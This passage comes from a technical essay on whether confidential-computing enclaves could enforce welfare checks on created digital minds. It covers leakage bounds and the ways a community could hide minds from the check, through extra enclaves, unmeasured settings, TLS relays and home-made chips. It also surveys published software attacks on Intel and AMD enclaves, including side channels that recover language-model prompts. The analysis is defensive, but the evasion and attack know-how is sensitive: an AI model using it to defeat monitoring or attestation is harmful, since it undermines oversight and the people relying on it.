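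They acknowledge that everyone has to trust the maker of the hardware, in this case Amazon. The parties could run the same audit on several makers' enclaves and each decide which result to believe, but then a single broken enclave would leak both the model and the test. In a welfare check, this would give the keeper more reliable verdicts but put the community's privacy at greater risk. The published protocols also leave out some details a real system would need, such as protection against replay attacks.

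An audit of this kind is also easier than a welfare check, because a model's weights stay the same after the test and a hash can show that the company is still using the model that passed. A created mind changes all the time, so yesterday's verdict describes a state that no longer exists. The welfare check is better protected against a dishonest auditor, however. In *Attestable Audits*, the auditor agrees on the test program with a regulator and the company never sees it, so an auditor who got a bad program past the regulator could hide pieces of the model in the digits of the score. In the proposal for created minds, the community reads the check before accepting it, and the verdict has no extra digits in which to hide data.

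Purely cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they require far more computing power. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a program produced a certain result from data its owner has committed to, and reveals nothing else about the data. Proofs have quickly become faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a language model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which handles about 110 tokens per second on one GPU for a model with 400 billion parameters that uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Even so, Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at about 72 times per GPU compared with ordinary use. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for his own system, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and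 he warns that repeated proofs would eventually leak secret weights. If the factor of 72 applied to minds, the example community could run and prove fewer than 140 of them, compared with thousands in enclaves.

### Private Cloud Compute

In 2024, Apple introduced a much larger service, Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a customer's phone or computer. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out the aim that nobody but the customer can read the data, not even Apple's staff.

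The customer's device checks that the attested software on a small set of servers appears in a public log, then encrypts each request for those servers. The equipment that routes the request can't decrypt it. A server computes the answer, returns it and deletes the request. Each server changes its disk encryption key at every restart, so anything accidentally left on the disk becomes unreadable.

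Outsiders can inspect the software without seeing anyone's data. Apple promised to publish every production version within 90 days of logging it, and nobody can remove a log entry without detection. Researchers can run a copy of the server software on a Mac, and AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. If communities' devices accepted only versions of the welfare check published in a similar log, the keeper could not quietly send one community a special version that leaked more.

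The servers also have no general-purpose logging, and only records in a format Apple specified in advance can leave them. A welfare check would need an even stricter rule, because a stray error message could reveal part of a mind's state.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) judged the design of Apple's Private Cloud Compute far better than many others, but pointed out that Apple could promise to retain no data only if the service does nothing more than answer requests. Training a model on people's data would necessarily retain some trace of it. A created mind resembles the training case because it has to keep memories from one day to the next. The check can delete the data it inspects, but the mind's own state has to stay on the community's disks.

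Apple designs the servers' chips, writes their software and approves their certificates, so a customer who verifies them still has to trust Apple's keys. In 2026 it began extending the service to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* requires components that could leak data if compromised to have attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple was still phasing in all the protections over the summer.

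The new design also keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine, away from outside input. Communities could do the same with the key that signs verdicts, so a mind that broke into the software running it would not automatically obtain the key. The mind might still be able to feed the check false readings.

A welfare check would have to open its software to inspection, as Private Cloud Compute does for a large private service, and publish signed results about secret data, as the enclave in *Attestable Audits* does. Private Cloud Compute alone gives outsiders no information about the requests it has processed.

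### How much the verdicts reveal

A message with k distinguishable forms carries at most log₂ k bits of information, so a verdict of "pass" or "fail" carries at most one bit. If the check sends one verdict per mind per day, the keeper learns at most 10,000 bits a day, or 3.65 million a year. The community could instead use another enclave to combine the daily results into a single verdict, which is "pass" only if every mind passes. The keeper would then learn at most 365 bits a year.

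These limits hold even if the check contains a trap that every reviewer missed, because they depend only on what the messages can carry. An honest check normally reveals less. If each mind fails with probability p, independently of the others, the average information in its verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 1/1,000 this is about 0.011 bits, so all 10,000 verdicts together reveal about 114 bits a day.

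Whether the upper limit is low enough depends on what the community wants to keep secret. A mind of 100 terabytes contains 8 × 10^14 bits, and leaking it at 10,000 bits a day would take more than 200 million years. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into 256 verdicts, about a fortieth of a day's output. If the whole community received only one verdict a day, leaking that key would take 256 days.

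Extra error codes raise the limit. If the check can send 14 error codes besides "pass" and "fail", each message has 16 possible forms and can carry 4 bits. Timing raises the limit further. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a program that could choose the second at which to send its verdict could convey another 16.4 bits.

| What the keeper can distinguish | Bits per verdict | Bits per day, one verdict per mind | Bits per year, one community verdict a day |
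|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, at a fixed time | 1 | 10,000 | 365 |
| 16 messages, at a fixed time | 4 | 40,000 | 1,460 |
| Pass or fail, at any second of the day | 17.4 | 174,000 | 6,350 |
| 16 messages, at any millisecond of the day | 30.4 | 304,000 | 11,100 |

The check's timing can also leak information, even without a deliberate trap. If the check takes longer on minds with more memories, its running time reveals roughly how much a mind remembers. FlashProve may have a similar weakness. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to generate a proof could leak information about the model's weights, although the proof itself hides them.

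To keep to the lowest limit, the check would have to send verdicts of equal length at fixed times and report every error as "fail". The keeper would also have to treat a missing verdict as a "fail", because otherwise the community could cut the power whenever it expected a bad result. The keeper therefore couldn't tell from a "fail" whether a machine had broken or a mind had been mistreated.

A single community verdict also makes false alarms much more common. If the check wrongly fails a healthy mind with probability f each day, and the errors are independent, the chance that a blameless community fails is

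1 − (1 − f)^10,000

With one error per 10,000 tests, the community would fail on 63% of days. Even with one error per million tests, it would fail on about 1% of days, or three or four times a year. The keeper would not know which mind had caused the alarm. If only one mind had caused it, the keeper could find that mind with at most 14 more one-bit answers, by repeatedly asking whether it was in a given half of the remaining group.

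## Could a community keep some minds out of the check's sight?

An attestation describes a single enclave, and a welfare check covers only the minds that pass through it. A community could use these limits to keep some minds unexamined without compromising any hardware or faking any signature or result.

### A second enclave on the same machine

An auditor can verify everything about one confidential virtual machine, but the operator controls the hypervisor underneath and can use it to start another one with different software. Gloria Z, who wrote her essay for a fellowship run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this "the gaping hole in this plan". The isolation that protects the check from the community also separates the virtual machines from each other, so the check cannot inspect the second one.

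She illustrates the problem with a data centre of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second. The operator declares that every GPU is fully occupied with permitted work but diverts 1% of the total:

0.01 × 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations per second

MIRI's proposed treaty sets a strict threshold of 10^24 operations. The diverted share would reach it in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, which Gloria Z rounds to about 100.

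The example community has the same hardware, so 1% of its computing could run 100 unseen minds. Together they would have lived about 32 years by the time they had used 10^24 operations. A treaty on AI training can tolerate leaks below that threshold because small training runs do little harm, but a welfare floor has no such threshold, since a mind can be in agony in its first second. To rule out one unseen mind running at full speed, the keeper would have to account for the community's computing to within one part in 10,000. A mind running at a tenth of that speed would use only one part in 100,000.

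The community could run hidden minds on 1% of every accelerator's time instead of taking whole accelerators out of service. This would be enough for 10,000 minds at a hundredth of normal speed, each living through about three and a half days a year. Every accelerator would still respond to the keeper and would seem only slightly slow. Storage would be a bigger obstacle, because a slow mind takes up as much memory as a fast one.

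Gloria Z partly answers this with resource accounting, which compares the declared work with the work the machines seem to have done. The auditor could measure power use and network traffic, or read activity counters on the chips, though those counters can leak secrets. The auditor could also demand, without warning, a quick calculation on data that should be in a GPU's fast memory. If the operator had moved the data out to make room for something else, the answer would come late. This would make hidden minds harder to run, but the community could still load them between challenges. Gloria Z says there is no settled design for ensuring that declarations are complete, even for a data centre whose location is known.

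The literature on AI treaties offers only limited help here. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared computing from ruling out undeclared computing, and describes six largely independent ways of doing both. But it addresses projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and a hundred hidden accelerators would fall far below that scale. One of the six methods intercepts the data that chips exchange, but a mind that fits on one accelerator might exchange very little. Whistleblowers and interviews could be more useful, since somebody has to run the hidden machines. However, Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices, which is a serious weakness if a community can copy its most loyal member to do the work.

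### Settings that the measurement leaves out

A community could also run the agreed software and change its behaviour through something the measurement does not cover. The best-documented example is Private Processing, the WhatsApp service mentioned earlier, which runs on AMD and NVIDIA hardware. It is meant to let an AI summarise people's messages without Meta, WhatsApp's owner, being able to read them. Trail of Bits put 12 weeks of work into reviewing the service before its launch, and its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity.

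Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes two instructive gaps in what the hardware measured. First, the enclave loaded a settings file after the hardware had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta could have used a setting to make the program load extra code, such as code that copied every message to another server, and the attestation would still have looked valid. Second, the measurement left out tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have added an imaginary device to these tables and given it access to protected memory.

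A welfare check could miss some minds if it relied on a settings file to identify which part of memory held them, or on a hardware table to count the attached accelerators. The community could leave some memory or accelerators out, and the check would give accurate results for the minds it examined but miss the rest.

Two more of the problems concerned how WhatsApp's app verified reports. The app accepted the security patch level that the AMD firmware reported, so an attacker who had compromised old firmware could have made that firmware report a newer version. The keeper would make the same mistake if it relied on the firmware version v in an attestation without comparing it with the chip maker's certificate. The reports also contained no timestamp or random number from the user, so anyone who stole one report and its keys could have used them indefinitely to run a fake server.

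Meta now restricts the settings, verifies the hardware tables at startup, checks the patch level against AMD's certificate and ties each report to a random number from the user's connection. It fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partially, and chose to leave eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits regards the issues as implementation errors rather than flaws in the idea of an enclave, but expects other projects to repeat them. It advises measuring everything the enclave loads and treating anything unmeasured as hostile.

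That advice is sound, though harder for the keeper to follow. Meta had hired the auditors and wanted the holes closed before its customers' messages were at risk. A community that wanted to hide minds would welcome a hole and have no reason to report it.

### One machine answering for another

The community controls the network that carries the keeper's questions. If one accelerator runs mistreated minds without a check, the community can forward the keeper's question to a compliant accelerator and return that accelerator's genuine answer.

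Some existing systems make it easy to hide minds from the check. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two ways of adding attestation to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections. In both, the server sends its attestation in place of the certificate that normally identifies it. The user therefore learns what software is running but not whose machine it is on, and an attacker can divert the connection to a different server.

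*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that such a diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine exposed to physical attack, and proposes that organisations vouch for the machines that belong to them. This makes sense for a cloud customer, but it would not help the keeper, because the community would be vouching for its own machines and can open any of them.

The keeper could instead maintain a register of chips and require each one to answer with its own attestation key, so that one accelerator could not stand in for another. A relay attack can still defeat this, because the report comes from the right chip while the encrypted connection ends somewhere else. Such an attack violates the requirement, given in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), that the environment a client approves must also be the one that receives its data.

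In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) studied whether attestation during the TLS handshake can meet this requirement. The handshake is the opening exchange in which two computers agree on their keys. They first arrive at a shared secret, much as the keeper and the enclave arrived at g^(ab). From it they derive a key for the rest of the handshake and then another for the data. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that analyses mathematical models of security protocols, to test seven ways of tying an attestation to the connection, as well as a method of their own.

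| What the attestation is tied to | Shared secret | Handshake key | Data key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random number from the client's TLS greeting | No | No | No |
| A random number the client sends for the attestation | No | No | No |
| A value derived during the handshake (the "early exporter") | Yes | No | No |
| The server's public key | No | No | No |
| The attestation number and the early exporter | Yes | No | No |
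| The attestation number and the public key | No | No | No |
| The attestation number, the early exporter and the public key | Yes | No | No |
| Their own proposal | Yes | Yes | No |

"Yes" means that the client can be sure the attestation belongs with that secret or key. The last column matters most for the keeper, because the keeper uses the data key to send the welfare check its secret seed. None of the methods secured that key, and Sardar and colleagues suspect that no attestation made only during the handshake can secure it without further assumptions.

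To carry out this attack, the community would first need to get a key out of the enclave. CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-33697*, a public record of the flaw in a product called Cocos AI, describes an attacker who has extracted a short-lived private key that the enclave used in the handshake. *TEE Anchor* assumes that this takes a physical attack, while Sardar and colleagues maintain that the failure can occur without physical access. A software hole like the ones at WhatsApp might be enough. With the key, the community could read the seed and learn when the inspections would take place. If verdicts came back over the same connection without a separate signature, the community could also write the verdicts itself.

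The first row of the table describes the method Meta adopted after the audit. That method stopped attackers from reusing old reports, but on this analysis it still permits relays. Trail of Bits recommended a stronger connection between the report and the handshake. Sardar and colleagues listed Meta's service as vulnerable in September 2026. Meta revised the design paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, in October, so the listing may be out of date.

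They favour finishing the handshake first and then attesting over the completed connection, which they believe can secure the data key. Sardar is also the first author of a proposed standard for this, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (2026), so he has a stake in the outcome. But others have acted on the findings. In July 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its code for attestation during the handshake, and one proposed standard was withdrawn by its authors. The company Privasys switched to attestation after the handshake in September.

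The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the problem. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for attestation that is fresh for each connection and bound to it, and for formal analysis while the standard is being drafted. The group has not yet chosen a design. Some proposals combine attestation during and after the handshake, but Sardar and colleagues consider attestation during the handshake useless complexity. Their paper is an individual submission and does not represent the IETF's position.

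### False states of minds

The check may run on the right machine with a complete measurement and still receive false data. Let s be a mind's state at one moment, x what it perceives, and F the program that runs it. Its next state is

s' = F(s, x)

A check that runs beside this program receives only the copy of s that the community sends, and that copy may belong to a happier mind. Repeating part of the computation can reveal the swap, but only if the community has already committed to the real state.

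If the check is on the path by which minds run, it reads the same state s that F is about to use to compute the mind's next moment. If the community substituted a happier state, F would continue from that state and the happier mind would be the one that continued, so the community could not fake a mind's contentment without running a contented mind.

Gloria Z points out that a program's presence at startup does not guarantee that anyone will run it. An attestation could therefore truthfully list a welfare check that no mind ever passed through. To prevent this, the program that computes the next state has to refuse to do so whenever a due check has not run.

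The enclave also has to be the only way to run a mind. If the community has an unencrypted copy of a mind from before it entered the enclave, it can run that copy on any other machine. Minds that began inside an enclave and left it only in encrypted form would be safer, but a mind made from a brain scan begins as an ordinary file.

A mind could also be inside a program that the check does not recognise as containing one. The community might declare a weather model or a game that contains a person. Baker and colleagues list a version of this problem as unsolved: even when trusted system software can read a chip's memory, someone still has to work out what code is running and where its models and data are, despite attempts to disguise them. Disguise is easier if the approved system lets members run their own programs. One of those programs could be an interpreter, which carries out the instructions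 of another program, and that second program could be a mind. An interpreted mind would usually run more slowly, but it could still suffer.

### Chips that run only approved software

The main response to these problems is to build chips that do nothing unless the approved software is present. Such compliance-locked chips would rely on secure boot, which checks at each stage that the next one carries a valid signature and stops if it does not. A measured boot, by contrast, only records what it loads.

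If the lock covered the hypervisor, the community could not start a second enclave without the check, because the approved hypervisor would block it. It also could not start a machine without the check and relay the keeper's questions elsewhere, or run an old copy of a mind on a spare accelerator if the spare was locked too. The lock would not fix a faulty measurement or an insecure connection, and a mind inside an approved interpreter would still be hidden.

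Baker and colleagues think that features built into AI chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of all their methods. They also warn of unsolved technical problems and untrustworthy suppliers, and note that insecure chips may need replacing. In the example, the community might have to replace all 10,000 accelerators before it could trust the lock.

It would also give up much of its freedom. Whoever signs the approved software decides what the community may compute, including its science, art and accounts. A member who wrote a new program would need permission to run it, unless the approved system accepted programs from anyone, in which case it would also accept the interpreter. Tightening the lock to prevent hidden minds therefore further limits what the community can do with its own computers. A signer could also refuse to approve an urgent repair, or demand an unrelated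 concession in return. Baker and colleagues worry that verification could centralise power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips.

The community could ask for an exemption for small devices, so that people could at least program their own phones, but the exemption would need a limit on the number of devices. If 100,000 unlocked devices each performed 10^12 operations per second, together they would perform 10^17, as much as the hundred accelerators in the original 1%. That is an upper limit, because coordinating the devices would be slow and each might lack the memory for its share of a mind.

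The lock also does not bind chips that the community makes itself, because the community would leave the lock out. These chips would have no certified key, appear on no register and send no reports, so the keeper would see nothing suspicious. Today a small group of companies makes nearly all advanced AI chips, so a regulator could hope to count the chips, but a community in the far future may have its own factory.

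The community's own chips would not have to be fast. Keeping rivals on slow hardware can help a government in a race to build powerful AI, but it does much less to prevent cruelty. Given enough memory, a home-made chip a hundred times slower than the approved ones could still run a human-like mind, which would live through three and a half days of whatever its owner chose each year. To find that mind, the keeper would need evidence from outside the approved hardware, such as unexplained power use, purchases of chip-making equipment or a community member willing to talk.

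## How often have enclaves been broken by software alone?

A community that cannot hide its minds from the check might try to break into the enclave that runs it. In 2026 alone, researchers published at least seven software-only attacks that bypass the protections of confidential virtual machines. The attacker in this research controls the hypervisor, and sometimes also the firmware that starts the machine. Enclaves are supposed to withstand this attacker, and a community that owns its computers has both kinds of control from the start. Some attackers also put an interposer on the memory wires, as in TEE.fail and DDRop, which The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) covers. Software attacks are easier to repeat, because once somebody has written one, the community can run it on the host machines of all 10,000 accelerators.

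### Leaks through the processor's internals

Waiting for every permission check would slow a processor down, so modern processors predict the outcome, carry on, and discard the work if the prediction was wrong. This is called speculative execution. The discarded work leaves traces in the cache, the small, fast memory inside the processor, and a program can detect them by timing its own memory accesses.

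Foreshadow, which Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published in 2018, exploited the way Intel processors guess ahead to read data from SGX enclaves. While guessing, the processor could briefly pass an enclave's data to a program outside it if the data was in the cache. The team first read ordinary secrets, then the attestation key from the enclave that Intel had built to sign reports. With this key they could sign valid reports for programs that had never run in an enclave. To protect customers' privacy, signatures at that time did not show which chip had made them, so one stolen key cast doubt on reports from many other machines. Intel learned of the flaw in January 2018. By August, when the flaw became public, Intel had updated the processors' microcode (their internal control program) to clear the cache when an enclave stops running. Affected machines also had to obtain new attestation keys.

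Data can leak without any guessing. The hypervisor manages a confidential virtual machine's memory and shares the processor's caches with it, so it can observe which parts of memory the machine uses. *TDXRay* (2026) describes four new signals of this kind on Intel TDX, which together let a malicious host see which small blocks of memory an unmodified confidential virtual machine touches, and when.

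This pattern can reveal what the encrypted memory contains. A language model's software splits text into fragments by looking them up in a table, and the text determines which parts of the table it reads. The researchers reconstructed users' prompts from a single recording of these lookups. They also recovered a secret key from a program that encrypts data with lookup tables, a well-known example of code that leaks this way.

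How much a created mind would reveal depends on its design. An emulation that updates every synapse at every step reads its memory in the same order whatever the mind is thinking, so the order of reads reveals little about its thoughts. A design that looks up memories only when it needs them would need less computation but leak more. If a mind kept returning to its memory of a quarrel, an administrator could perhaps see that it was reading the same memory repeatedly, but might not learn what the memory contained.

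AMD reviewed the research for any effect on its own chips. Its security notice, *TDXRay* (2026), classes the techniques as known and outside what SEV-SNP is designed to prevent, and advises developers to write programs whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secrets. The researchers also suggest oblivious RAM, which keeps shuffling data so that the addresses reveal nothing, but this requires many extra memory accesses. They regard it as a short-term remedy and want better hardware. Until that exists, the welfare check's developers would have to prevent such leaks, for instance by having the check read each mind in full and in a fixed order.

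*SKYFALL*, from researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, became public in November 2026 and affects AMD processors. To find cached data quickly, these processors predict its location from a short hash of its address. Two addresses can share a hash, and a host can exploit such a collision to infer data it isn't allowed to read. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. They had altered the machine to pause while the key was exposed, though they think a real attacker could recover the key without this change. In the proposal, such a key might unlock a stored mind. AMD's microcode fix is dated 12 August, and the company planned to send server makers further firmware in November.

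### Errors forced on the protected program

An attacker can also make a protected program go wrong without first reading its memory. *Plundervolt* (2019) showed that lowering an Intel processor's voltage through a software control could cause arithmetic errors in SGX enclaves that revealed secret keys. Intel responded with updates that let machines lock the control. In 2023, Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues showed in *CacheWarp* how a host could make a confidential virtual machine on an AMD chip lose recent changes to its memory and continue with old values, which was enough to break into the virtual machine. AMD issued new microcode in response.

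*Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) got a similar result on both SEV-SNP and TDX by sending false interrupts. An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor stop its current work and run a short response routine. Some of these routines change data the rest of the program relies on, and the hypervisor decides when to send the signal.

The StackWarp attack became public in January 2026. A program's stack is the part of memory that stores what to do after a subtask finishes, and the processor keeps a pointer to the current place in it. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) explains that a hypervisor can use an undocumented setting to shift this pointer inside a confidential virtual machine on an AMD chip, which makes the victim jump to the wrong instruction or use the wrong data. The attacker has to run a program on the same processor core at the same time, which a feature called hyperthreading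 allows.

Researchers at the CISPA institute in Germany used StackWarp to log in without the correct password and run their own code in the kernel. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), they could also recover an RSA signing key from one faulty signature. An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, p and q, whose product is public. Signing programs often do the calculation separately for each prime to save time. If an error affects only the half that uses q, the signature is correct with respect to p but wrong with respect to q, and anyone who has it can use that difference to work out p.

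If a welfare check signed its verdicts with such a key, one bad signature could let the community forge passing verdicts from then on. The check could verify each signature before sending it, which takes little time, but an attacker who can redirect the program might also make it skip the verification.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* dates the first fixes to the summer of 2025, about half a year before the flaw became public. Ruiyi Zhang, one of the researchers, advised operators to turn off hyperthreading on machines that most need protection. CISPA considers all five generations of AMD's Zen processors vulnerable, but AMD lists server chips from the first two generations as unaffected, possibly because SEV-SNP first appeared in the third.

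### Misdirected memory traffic

SEV-SNP depends on a table in main memory that records the owner of each page of memory and the access that owner is allowed. The hardware checks this table before allowing access. A small security processor on the same chip fills in the table when the machine starts and also signs attestations. One entry protects the table itself, but only after the security processor has written that entry.

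*RMPocalypse* (2025) describes an attack made while the security processor is filling in the table. A temporary barrier guards the table during this time, but it had a gap, and a single eight-byte write through it compromised the entire table. The attack worked on every generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The researchers could read a protected machine's secrets and forge its attestations. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD released fixes.

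Four attacks published in 2026 interfere with the traffic between the security processor and the memory. AMD's server processors consist of several pieces of silicon joined by a network called the Infinity Fabric, which carries each read and write to its destination. Motherboards differ, so their firmware has to configure part of this network at startup. AMD doesn't trust that firmware, so it has the security processor check the configuration, but the checks missed several ways to misuse the network. An attacker could stop the security processor's messages from arriving, which made it fail even when it was working correctly.

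In the first, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, changed the routes so that the security processor's writes to the table disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the machine still indicated a successful start. The host could then switch a protected machine into debug mode after it had passed attestation, and read its memory without the machine detecting it. The host could also pass off a malicious program as a trusted one. The researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5 chips and reported it to AMD in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists fixes for three generations of server chips, released to server makers between 26 November and 15 December 2025.

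In *BreakFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the security processor use its privileges for the attacker. The network delivered data that the processor meant to write to ordinary memory to the chip's control settings instead. The host could use this to remove a barrier that keeps other devices out of protected memory. The researchers forged attestations and turned on debug mode in every attempt, on Zen 4 and Zen 5. They informed AMD on 26 September 2025, and AMD (2026) dates its server fixes to the same few weeks as those for Fabricked.

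Staleus (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), an attack made public in June, makes the security processor work with old data. A processor's cores often keep the newest version of some data in their caches and update main memory later. Normally the chip's internal network checks the caches first, so every part of the chip sees the newest version. Schlüter and Shinde found a setting that lets the hypervisor turn off this check for the security processor. They could then read and change the memory of a machine that had already passed attestation.

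The researchers report that Staleus succeeds every time on Zen 4 and Zen 5. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes the attack as dependent on precise timing, which makes it sound much less reliable. I'd give the researchers' figure more weight because they built and ran the attack. AMD received their report in September 2025 and released server fixes in November and December.

The fourth attack, *Mior* (2026), became public in November. It sends the security processor's startup data to a device the attacker controls instead of main memory. The team used a graphics card because they believe the security processor reads the data back to check it, and the card could return the expected values. The Hacker News reports that the attack exposed and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, a malicious virtual machine produced attestations with a harmless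 machine's measurement. In the proposal, a milder program could pass as the agreed welfare check in the same way.

The team tested Mior on one Zen 5 chip and thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be vulnerable too. AMD's first firmware fix is dated 12 August 2026, and the company planned to give server makers another update in December.

### Leaked secrets and forged passes

The table compares Foreshadow with the attacks published in 2026. The dates for AMD's fixes are when AMD released them, often to server makers, who then had to prepare updates for their own machines.

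| Attack | Year | Product | Could secrets leak? | Could attestations be forged? | From report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | 2018 | Intel SGX | Yes | Yes, with a stolen key | At most seven months |
| StackWarp | 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Not shown, but the program could be changed after attestation | First fixes in summer 2025, before publication |
| Fabricked | 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Yes | About three to four months |
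| BreakFAST | 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Yes | Two to three months |
| TDXRay | 2026 | Intel TDX | Yes | Not shown | Software countermeasures only |
| Staleus | 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Not shown, but memory could be changed after attestation | About two to three months |
| Mior | 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Yes | First fix in August 2026, another planned for December |
| Skyfall | 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Not shown | First fix in August 2026, another planned for November |

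A leak mainly threatens privacy. An intruder who takes over a host machine, or a member who abuses administrator rights, could use a leak to read the thoughts and memories that the community refused to show the keeper. The welfare check can still work, and its passing results can still be correct.

A forged report may reveal nothing private, but it lets the community mistreat its minds, because the keeper receives a valid pass for a machine on which no test was run. Changing the check after a genuine attestation has the same effect, so StackWarp and Staleus are as dangerous here as attacks that forge the report.

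A leak that reveals a key can also make forgery possible. Foreshadow extracted Intel's attestation key, and a community that obtained the verdict key could forge verdicts. The keeper's secret seed could leak too. The keeper could reduce this risk by sending an unpredictable request at the moment of each inspection, so that the enclave never had to store a month's schedule, but the community would then need a reliable connection to the keeper.

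Repairs cannot undo a leak or a forgery. An intruder who has read a leaked memory still knows what was in it. New firmware and new keys can stop further forgeries, but the keeper can't tell which earlier passes were genuine.

### What the record shows

Critics can make a strong case from AMD's history. Zhang and colleagues note that the company had claimed SEV-SNP would prevent all integrity attacks. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published RMPocalypse and four attacks through the Infinity Fabric. Mior, which also works on firmware from before the Fabricked fix, exploits a separate flaw in the startup process that remained after that fix.

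*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, by the researchers who found these flaws, attributes them to a change in how AMD's Infinity Fabric is used. AMD designed it for speed and flexibility at a time when the security processor didn't have to guard against the computer's owner. Confidential computing treats the owner as an adversary, but the owner's software could still reconfigure the Infinity Fabric. The researchers think this calls for a new design from the ground up.

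Others could see the same record as ordinary maintenance of very complicated products. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD announced more than 200 vulnerabilities in one round that November. These included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software and many in AMD's graphics products, and some fixes were still pending. Makers also look for flaws themselves. In February, AMD (2026) published a batch found in internal and outside audits, including a serious weakness in a debugging interface. AMD also released its server fixes for Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus months before the attacks became public.

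The long list of AMD flaws doesn't prove that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study how Intel checks the equivalent part of its processors, but gave up because the mechanism was secret and undocumented. AMD had published more documentation and code, so they could examine its chips more closely. ETH Zurich researchers developed RMPocalypse and all four attacks through the fabric, which suggests that the record of known flaws depends heavily on what a few skilled people choose to study.

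I think the case for ordinary maintenance is reasonable for a cloud customer, because the cloud company has a reputation to protect and normally wants to install security updates. But a community that wants to mistreat minds would keep quiet about a flaw in the chip or a gap in the measurement, so the number of published flaws is only a minimum.

The time from report to fix also leaves out most of the danger. AMD's Zen 4 server chips went on sale in November 2022, and the fix for Staleus on these chips came in December 2025. If the flaw was there from the start, it was open for about 37 months, although AMD fixed it within two or three months of learning of it. Over those 37 months, the 10,000 minds in the example would live through about 31,000 years in total, and the keeper could not be sure of any pass from that period.

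Severity ratings are a poor guide here too. AMD rates Fabricked 5.9 out of 10 and Staleus 4.0, partly because an attacker needs administrator privileges. That requirement justifies a lower rating for many attacks on ordinary computers, but not here, because the community already has those privileges.

Checking the firmware version in each attestation helps the keeper only if that version shows which fixes a machine has. AMD lists the firmware versions to look for with Fabricked, but in September 2026 it removed the equivalent values from its BreakFAST notice. AMD's packages for its newest server chips contained both fixes, so on those chips the version listed for Fabricked might also show that a machine has the BreakFAST fix, but the keeper would have to confirm this with AMD.

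The keeper might also want to know how many flaws remain. Suppose it hires two teams that work separately. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so perhaps it found half of all the flaws there are:

total ≈ 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. But if some flaws are much harder to find than others, both teams will tend to miss the harder ones, and the estimate will be too low. A community with superhuman ability would also be most likely to find those flaws first.

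Given this evidence, current confidential virtual machines are a poor basis for a welfare floor when the owner is the suspected violator. The evidence applies less to a chip designed for this purpose from the start.

### Would a more capable keeper do better?

Human engineers built these products quickly and had to sell them. A superintelligent keeper might have more patience and less commercial pressure. It could also rely much more on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification and having a computer check the proof. Such a proof covers every possible input, including those that tests would miss.

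In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published such a proof for seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took about 20 person-years. In 2017 Andrew Ferraiuolo and colleagues presented Komodo, which applies the method to enclaves. They moved much of the work of managing enclaves out of the hardware and into a small program, then proved that this program protects an enclave's confidentiality and integrity. Updating the program can change how the enclaves work without replacing the chip.

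For a welfare check, the proof would have to show that an observer learns only the verdict. Let s₁ and s₂ be two possible states of the enclave, and write s₁ ≈ s₂ if they look the same from outside. A simplified version of the condition is

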